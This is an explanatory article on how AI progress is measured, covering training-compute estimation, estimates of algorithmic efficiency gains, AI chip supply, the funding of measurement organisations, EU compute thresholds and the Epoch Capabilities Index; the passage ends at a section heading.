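# How policymakers, investors and researchers use measurements of AI progress

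## What do measures of AI progress measure?

People use several kinds of measures to track how fast AI is advancing, because progress has no agreed unit. Input measures cover the money, chips and computation that go into building an AI system. Efficiency measures relate those inputs to results. Capability measures are scores on tests of what the finished system can do. Effect measures cover how many people use it, what they pay and whether they get more work done.

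An AI system's scores on capability measures often don't match how well it does real work. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that produces many widely used measurements, gave six leading systems tasks from its own staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, none met the standard the institute sets for employees. The six included the two systems with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

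### Training, and the terms that go with it

Most of the measures concern large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, often hundreds of billions, and training is the process that sets them.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each of trillions of tokens from the ones before it, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The average error is the pretraining loss. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Post-training is all the training after pretraining. Developers show the model examples of good answers, and in reinforcement learning they give it problems to attempt and reward good results. Developers use post-training to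 create "reasoning models", which write out long intermediate working before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first in September 2024.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP per second is a different quantity that measures a chip's speed. Training compute became the standard input measure largely because of scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute.

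Algorithmic efficiency means how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Researchers call its growth algorithmic progress or software progress. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, thinks "algorithmic" is probably a misnomer, since much of the gain may come from better data. Developers can also gain efficiency through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some base year. A developer who uses ten times the training compute of an older run, with methods three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute. Training compute is easier to measure than the efficiency gain, for which the estimates Ho collected range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Efficiency gains reach customers as lower prices. Epoch AI estimates that the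 cost of running a model at fixed performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance.

A benchmark measures capability with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a scoring rule. Models reach the top of most benchmarks within a few years, so no single benchmark is a good measure of long-run progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed ECI scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Another measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

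Capability scores have no natural scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares the ECI to IQ because modelling assumptions determine the spacing between points. The highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. It is fair to call the first rate faster, but it is "more than twice as fast" only on the ECI's own scale.

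A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time. Epoch AI's *Overview* of its database gives a rule that is easier to apply, which counts a model as frontier if it was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

Measures of AI's effects are the most scattered group. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. This share depends on both how many authors use AI and how many are willing to admit it. Productivity is harder to measure because people judge their own badly. METR's *Why donate* page describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. AI research acceleration, the factor by which AI tools speed up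 AI development, is also a productivity measure and has the same problem.

### Six operations per parameter per token

For a standard language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide explains the factor of 6. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes twice as many, adding 4 FLOP. If the developer trains on the same data several times, its tokens count each time.

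Take 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released with open weights in 2024:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for AI developers give two methods for estimating training compute, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware used. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The Commission's estimate of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP matches the formula's result and is about a five-hundredth of the Llama total.

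Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token. N should include only those active parameters, so for a model with a trillion parameters of which 50 billion are active, N is 50 billion. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses how complex architectures make the count difficult and argues for standard methods.

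The bigger omissions are the computations a company does outside the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared the cost of final training runs with total research and development spending on compute at three companies. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which had published their spending in order to list on the stock exchange. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The final runs' share of computation is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time. The MiniMax figure is also uncertain because it includes the company's Hailuo video models, and Denain and Wu could only estimate that the main one cost between $5 million and $51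 million. Without the video models, the figure drops to about 12%.

The formula also fits post-training poorly. In reinforcement learning the model generates many attempts at each problem, which uses compute that a count of pretraining tokens leaves out, and companies publish little about how much reinforcement learning they do. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes to a shift of effort towards post-training on a smaller model. A chart of training compute alone would therefore show a decline for OpenAI in 2025, while its yearly spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

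### When the company discloses nothing

Developers of frontier models now rarely publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, usually 30–50%. For example, OpenAI said that training ImageGPT, an early image model, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch AI multiplies that by 86,400 seconds per day, the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed 30% utilisation to get an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

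If even the hardware is secret, Epoch estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose scores and compute are both public. Using these estimates to study how compute affects scores would be circular, and Epoch tells users to exclude them from such analyses.

Epoch labels an estimate "confident" if the true value should lie within a factor of 3 with 90% probability, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of about 31. Its estimate for GPT-4, for years the reference point for frontier training, is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports. Estimates for the newest models are often only informed guesses. For example, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP as the probable figure for Anthropic's Mythos 5. This may well be right, but no disclosure supports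 it.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown by a factor of about 10,000 overall. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is 4× to 6× a year, which compounds over three years to a range of 64× to 216×.

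The long-term trend in training compute is fairly robust. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, found that compute for notable models of every kind grew 4.1× a year (interval 3.7–4.6×) from 2010 to May 2024. Its estimate for the period after February 2022 is much less certain, at 4.4× a year (interval 1.5–11.8×), so claims that compute growth has recently sped up or slowed down deserve suspicion. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

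Bigger budgets account for roughly three quarters of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Training costs rise by about 3.5× a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023 (Epoch AI gives an interval of 36–66%). Multiplying the two gives growth of 5.2× a year, close to the measured 5×, though the periods don't quite match.

Epoch AI measures the world's supply of AI chips in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Chip companies do not consistently disclose unit sales, so Epoch estimates Nvidia's by dividing its reported revenue by estimated prices. Readers can check this procedure on Epoch AI's *Methodology* page. Nvidia's chief executive said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million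 Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These estimates are respectably close for an outsider, and the differences are in line with Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* documentation, where most 90% intervals span a factor of about two.

The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. People still quote an older figure, repeated in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), that total capacity has grown by 3.3× a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7–4.1×). That period includes the 2023 surge. Total capacity passed 15 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

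Frontier training compute has therefore been growing faster than the supply of new chips. Leading companies could manage this partly because they used only a modest share of the world's chips and kept increasing it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this can't continue indefinitely, because once a few companies hold most of the chips, the growth of their compute depends on total chip production.

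### Who produces the numbers, and who pays

Epoch AI uses information that is open to the public, such as papers, company accounts, building permits and satellite images of data centers, but it looks at more of it than the public does. Its largest funder is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, whose grants listed on Epoch AI's *Our funding* page total about $48 million since 2022, nearly half of it from October 2026. Epoch has also done work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the hedge fund Bridgewater, the EU's AI Office and the British government, and it holds some AI and semiconductor stocks. It says it does not lobby.

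Funding has caused trouble for Epoch AI once, when it was late to disclose that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. Epoch's *What is Epoch* page calls the late disclosure a mistake and concedes that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the results of OpenAI's own models.

METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizon, has closer ties to AI companies. It is funded by donations, and the companies give it model access and free usage. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and that it accepts donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. Because METR's access lets it see evidence that no one else outside the companies has, readers must sometimes take its word for what it saw.

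Artificial Analysis is a business that publishes free model comparisons and sells research and testing to companies, including some that make the models it ranks. Its founders told the podcast Latent Space that companies "can't pay us for" better results. It also uses "mystery shopper" checks, which Web Directions' *Artificial Analysis* summary describes as a guard against manipulation by model developers. The version of its Intelligence Index that Raschka describes averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

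Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly compilation, has worked with Epoch on the cost of AI development, so if both report similar training costs, the figures may well come from a single estimate. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute are publicly funded and test models that companies share with them. They also rely on the same few organisations. The EU's AI Office, for example, has bought consulting from Epoch and receives technical assistance from METR.

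AI companies see nearly everything, including the exact compute used in each run and how their own staff use the models, and they choose what to publish. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey that the public saw only in summary.

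### A number that triggers a decision, and a number that supports one

Some laws and policies use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which they apply to a model or its developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or when the developer expects that it will. The notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. The duty to notify depends on the amount of compute, not on anyone's opinion of the model, so measurement error can determine whether the duty applies. The estimate for the 405-billion-parameter model above is 3.8 times the threshold. The model would still be over the threshold if that estimate were three times too high, but not if it were ten times too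 high.

Far more often, people cite a number to support a decision they could have reached without it. An executive who shows the 5× trend before ordering chips, for example, could have shown revenue instead. A number triggers a decision if a rule would have forced a different outcome had the number alone been different. If the outcome would have depended on whom the number persuaded, the number is only support, and determining whether it persuaded anyone requires separate evidence, which is usually scarce.

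The same measurement can be used first as evidence about whether to adopt a rule and later as part of the rule. *Training compute thresholds* analyses compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and a legislator can cite such work for or against having a threshold. Once the threshold is law, the FLOP count triggers duties, and the dispute shifts to what should be counted. The Commission's guidelines therefore include an annex on which computation a developer should include.

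## How fast is AI training becoming more efficient, and how well is that known?

Most researchers who have tried to measure AI training efficiency find that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls several-fold each year. The rate is poorly known. Central estimates range from about 1.6× to 60× a year, partly because data are limited and partly because people use "algorithmic progress" to mean different quantities.

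### The curve that moves left

A chart can show gains in training efficiency by plotting capability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal one, where each step to the right means ten times more compute. As a developer trains larger models with the same methods, the results form a rising curve. Better methods or data let the developer reach each level of capability with less compute, which shifts the curve to the left. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain. If a score that used to take 10²⁴ FLOP now takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the gain is 5×.

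The picture also shows why effective compute is the product of training compute and efficiency. If methods are G times as efficient as those of the base year, training with compute C achieves what the old methods would have needed G × C to achieve. If training compute grows by a factor of c each year and efficiency by a factor of g, effective compute grows by a factor of c × g each year, and by a factor of (c × g)ᵗ over t years.

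Using a single G means assuming that the whole curve shifts by the same distance, so that a new method helps a small model as much as a large one. The calculation also fails for distillation. Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's newsletter that a developer can use an existing model to reproduce that model's abilities with less compute, but that distillation doesn't give the developer a more capable model for the same compute.

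### Fitting lines and fitting equations

Nearly all estimates start from a list of released models, with the training compute, a capability score and the release date of each.

In the simpler method, the researcher picks a capability level, such as a score of 40 on some index, and lists the models that reached it in order of release. The researcher keeps only the models that used less compute than every earlier one on the list, then fits a line to their compute, on a logarithmic scale, against release date. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in compute needed to reach that level. The researcher repeats this at other levels and averages the slopes.

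Each line usually has only a handful of points, which can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. The method is also sensitive to data errors. It keeps only the models that used the least compute, so a model whose compute was underestimated will tend to set the trend.

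The other method fits one equation to all the models together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, with the technique that Epoch now uses for the ECI. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of a developer's methods. To find k, they compared models that share a training recipe and differ in size. Only three families had enough data, the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models from Meta, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Subtracting k × ln(compute) from a model's capability leaves its b, which rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models that were not distilled. A rise in b has the same effect on capability as multiplying compute by exp(rise/k), so the yearly efficiency gain is

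exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. With the Llama 2 value of 0.20, the gain is 4× a year. With the Llama 3.1 value of 0.12, it is 20×, because a smaller k means that less of the improvement comes from compute and more from better methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but found no good reason to drop it. Across the three families, their intervals run from 1× to 50× a year. This large uncertainty comes from relying on twelve models made by one company.

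### From 1.6× to 60×

The most quoted figure, 3× a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. As summarised in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the 2024 paper found that across 231 models, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×.

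This finding covers only the period before the first reasoning models. A recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives 2–6× a year, which matches the original interval, and attributes it to a 2024 study.

A more serious problem with the 2024 paper than its age is that its model wrongly assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction. For example, if developers with better methods tend to use less compute, the fit will understate the effect of compute and overstate the effect of time. Growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper found, which Ho, its first author, calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". If that applies to the exponential growth rate,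 3× a year becomes about 1.13× a year. But a 2025 estimate by Whitfill and two colleagues, also listed in Ho's review for Epoch AI, was again 3×, with an interval of 2× to 40×.

The 60× figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher fitted lines to data on models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch's compute estimates and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A weighted average of the slopes was about 60× a year, and the median was 16×. Scher's overall guess was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

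Critics objected that a few inefficient models drove the result. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and xAI's Grok 3 used a great deal of compute for what they could do, which made the models that followed look like breakthroughs in efficiency. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average was 44× and the median 16×, so they account for some of the headline figure but none of the median. The more lasting problem is that the slopes at different capability levels ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year, which is too wide a spread for any average to be precise.

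Scher also specified that the number describes catch-up, meaning how quickly someone can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Developers who are catching up can copy and distil, so the rate at which better methods advance the frontier may be quite different.

The lowest estimate is 1.6× a year, from Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026). Gundlach used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Every record comes with its code and training curves, which makes the contest unusually good evidence in that respect. Contestants have achieved a gain of roughly 30×, which Gundlach spreads over the seven years since GPT-2, the 2019 model that the contest's baseline imitates. However, the data and model size are fixed, so the contest can't measure gains from better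 data or from methods that only help large models. Some of the winning methods also probably don't work at larger sizes. With a rough allowance for better data, Gundlach's estimate rises to about 2.2× a year.

None of these estimates deals properly with post-training, because companies disclose so little about the compute it uses. The gains from post-training may be large. According to Epoch AI, at least on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Ho's review puts the efficiency gain from the early reasoning models at roughly 10×.

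Ho's best guess is that training as a whole, including post-training, becomes 10× more efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho warns that this guess could easily change. But a gain of "several times a year" is better supported than that warning suggests, because quite different approaches agree on it. One simple comparison uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This comparison gives a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

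| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (updated) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining, frontier models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 60× (weighted mean) | 2× to 200×, around a guess of 20× |
| Gundlach, 2026 | A small model with fixed data | 1.6× | none given |
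| Ho's review for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

People inside AI companies have better data, but their numbers are hard to interpret. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that training efficiency was improving about 4× a year. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that such figures count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger number is harder to coordinate, so the chips run at 40% of their peak speed instead of 60%. If its engineers then get back to 60%, they may record a 1.5× efficiency gain. An outsider who assumes a constant 60% has already counted the same gain as extra compute. Byrnes calls this a guess and says he has no experience training language models.

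### Gains that grow with scale

All the estimates above treat an efficiency gain as a single number that applies to models of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training their own models. They first replaced components of a small modern Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than 2×. The gains also overlapped, so the changes they tested together made the Transformer 7.9× as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network which Transformers began to replace in 2017, rather than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

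They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformers' efficiency advantage grew with compute. In the paper's first version, the modern Transformer was 6.3× as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, was more than 20,000×. The revised version reports 7.9× and 29× for the two measurements. Its extrapolated total is 3,360×, but that is at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the paper takes as the scale of 2023, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

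The fitted curves show where the growing gap comes from. In the revised version they are

LSTM: error = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: error = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

where 1.9 is the estimated error that no amount of compute can remove. Setting the two errors equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows with its own compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

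In the first version, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP for Transformers and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the 20,000× figure is extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond the largest Transformer and six beyond the largest LSTM. Over that range, small errors in the exponents change the result greatly. When Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, while holding the curve to its measured value at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but weak evidence of how large it is in frontier models.

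If this is right, much of what looks like a stream of inventions is one invention whose benefit grows with compute budgets. Byrnes imagines developers switching from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changing nothing except the amount of compute. The usual methods would still report algorithmic progress every year, because they would be comparing ever larger Transformers with ever larger hypothetical LSTMs. The measured rate can depend entirely on the choice of comparison. In an example from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, mixture-of-experts models of growing size improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, over which their advantage is a constant 2×.

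Efficiency would therefore have improved much more slowly without the growth in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses the first version's numbers to estimate a total gain of 21,400× with the actual growth in compute, and 155× if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a similar difference for pretraining, where efficiency improves 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× a year at the frontier. This means large developers have probably gained more than small ones from the same published ideas.

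The paper's experiments leave out many techniques. A forum reply to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists some used in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two advanced Chinese open-weight models. These techniques include new ways to compress the model's working memory and a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. The 2× estimate for mixture-of-experts models may also be too low. Forethought points to two studies that estimated gains of 7× and 20×, and both found that the gain grows with compute. That would make the total gain larger and scale dependence more important. But growing compute can't be the whole explanation, since models kept improving during 2025, when training compute barely grew.

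### Better data and borrowed compute

Better data is the other main candidate explanation. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that newer models are efficient largely because developers train them on material that resembles the tests. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Meta trained the older Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. Millidge notes that Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures this ability.

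In the best direct test, published in September 2026 as *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on every combination. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data made training 12.0× more efficient, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe made it 3.7× more efficient. Making both changes gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. That is only a third of the product of the two separate gains, so here too the improvements overlap.

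It is unclear whether data matters as much at the frontier. Patel and Han suspect that it doesn't, because large models can absorb junk data that small models have little room for. They also think their measure understates the contribution of model research, much of which went into making very large training runs possible. Gundlach attributes part of the "data" gain to better use of data, since GPT-2's developers went over a small dataset many times, while a modern replication goes once through a much larger one. Gundlach puts the gain from data quality alone at perhaps 2–4× over the period.

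Distillation and synthetic data can produce larger gains than any of these, but some of the gain comes from how training compute is counted. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of the original BERT model with about 3% of its training compute, which makes it more than thirty times as efficient if its compute is counted alone. This usual way of counting leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT learned from. The omission hardly matters to a company that wants to match a rival's model, because the rival has already trained it, but it matters a lot for forecasts of the frontier, because the most capable model has no better model to learn from.

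### Some developers get far more out of the same compute

Some companies also have better methods than others at any one time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to split each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, into the effects of compute, release period, developer and everything else.

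Microsoft, the most efficient developer in their data, got about 61× as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3× as much. Microsoft's figure is probably due in part to its Phi models, which are small and rely heavily on synthetic data, so it may include borrowed compute of the kind just described. Differences within companies were nearly as large. After allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41× as efficient as one at the 10th. An efficiency estimate based on a few models may therefore mostly reflect which models were included.

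Estimates from the same dataset also vary widely with what is measured. Progress shared by all developers came to 7.5× between the first and last periods, or roughly 3.4× a year. The least compute that a major developer used to pass a fixed, low score fell by a factor of 50 over about two years. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. Fitting lines through record-holders measures something like these two declines, while fitting an equation to all models measures something like the shared progress. This difference explains much of the gap between 3× and 60×.

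These differences matter less at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to their compute, which grew by a factor of almost 5,000 over the period. Efficient methods mattered much more for small models, where they reduced the compute a developer needed to build a decent one.

### Why a falling price is weaker evidence

Prices are public, unlike training compute, so they are a tempting substitute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied archived token prices by the number of tokens that models used on benchmarks to get the cost of a whole test. For the best-value models, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by 5× to 10× a year between April 2024 and late 2025. This is much slower than the upper end of Epoch's range of 9× to 900×, which uses prices per token. Per-token prices can understate the cost of using reasoning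 models, which are often cheap per token but write many tokens.

Prices can fall without any gain in efficiency, because chips get cheaper or companies cut their margins to win customers. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer and which should therefore sell at close to cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a price decline of about 3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the figure for graduate-level science questions as 3.22×, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×.

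This figure's similarity to the 3× for training is largely a coincidence. The price figure is for running models, and Byrnes argues that most of the decline comes from distillation, in which companies use ever better large models to train small ones. The rate of decline also depends on the level of performance. On the science questions, prices fell by 31× a year for the highest scores and by only 1.7× for the lowest. Lower prices also don't necessarily reduce customers' bills. The cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because people moved to larger models that reason for longer.

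The cost of training can mislead in the same way. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimates that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and that nanochat, which matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for 6× of this, better data for 8×, better learning algorithms for 5× and engineering optimisations for 2.5×. On that split, the gain without the hardware is 100×, or 1.9× a year. A large fall in cost can therefore go with a modest yearly gain in efficiency.

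### Two years at different rates

If training compute keeps growing by 5× a year, it will grow by 25× in two years. Over the same two years, effective compute will grow by 25 × 9 = 225× if efficiency grows by 3× a year, or by 25 × 100 = 2,500× if efficiency grows by 10× a year. The table adds Gundlach's low figure and the top of Ho's interval.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after two years | Share of growth due to compute (log scale) | Years until a capability needs 1% of the compute |
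|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 64× | 77% | 9.8 |
| 3× | 225× | 59% | 4.2 |
| 10× | 2,500× | 41% | 2.0 |
| 50× | 62,500× | 29% | 1.2 |

Anyone who reports a single figure for effective compute is choosing a row of this table. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5× for better hardware, 2.5× for larger investment and a factor for efficiency to get 10× a year, or 100× in two years, which it calls conservative. The figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* imply between 100× and 900× over two years.

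Some conclusions hold in every row. Effective compute grows faster than training compute, and poorer developers will eventually be able to afford a capability that only the richest can afford today. A forecast that extends past trends is also fairly safe. Capability has risen at a known pace, about 0.55 units a year on the scale of Ho and colleagues, and the contributions of compute and efficiency must add up to that pace however they are divided. A forecaster who assumes that efficiency grows 10× a year rather than 3× must therefore also assume that each doubling of effective compute adds less capability. Both assumptions predict the same capability as long as the trends in compute and efficiency continue.

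The two views lead to different forecasts if compute stops growing at its usual rate. If it stopped growing altogether, progress would continue at 41% of its former pace on the 3× view and at 59% on the 10× view. Both numbers would be lower if efficiency gains depend on scale, because some of the measured efficiency growth would stop when compute stopped growing. Multiplying the growth rates of compute and efficiency hides this effect because it treats them as independent. The same uncertainty makes it harder to tell whether software progress could sustain itself without more chips.

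Better methods also contribute more than compute only if efficiency improves by more than 5× a year, which is within the plausible range. Timing is even less certain. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute is about four years behind if efficiency improves 3× a year and two years behind if it improves 10×, and less if it can distil the leader's model. Regulators who set a fixed compute threshold face the same uncertainty, because efficiency gains erode the threshold and *The Closing Window* (2026) can only place the rate between 3× and 60× a year.

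## What do capability scores and time horizons say about real work?

Most people judge what a model can do by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's time horizon. Both measures have risen quickly since 2024 and rank models sensibly. They are much less reliable for estimating how much work a company can hand over to a model, because models fail more often on the tasks employees give them than on test tasks of similar length. Researchers disagree about the size of this gap, and the largest published estimates depend on a demanding standard of success.

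### One score from many benchmarks

To compare models that took different tests, Epoch AI borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. The method gives each model a capability C, which is its ECI. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

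A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit models' actual scores. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because it is hard to tell from a score near 0% or 100% how weak or strong a model is.

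The formula determines only relative positions, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other scores can change when new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154.0 in an analysis of data up to December 2025 and 153.1 in a later one.

These shifts are smaller than the uncertainty in each score. In Epoch AI's table of record holders, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so there is almost no basis for a headline about which model is ahead.

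### What ten points are worth

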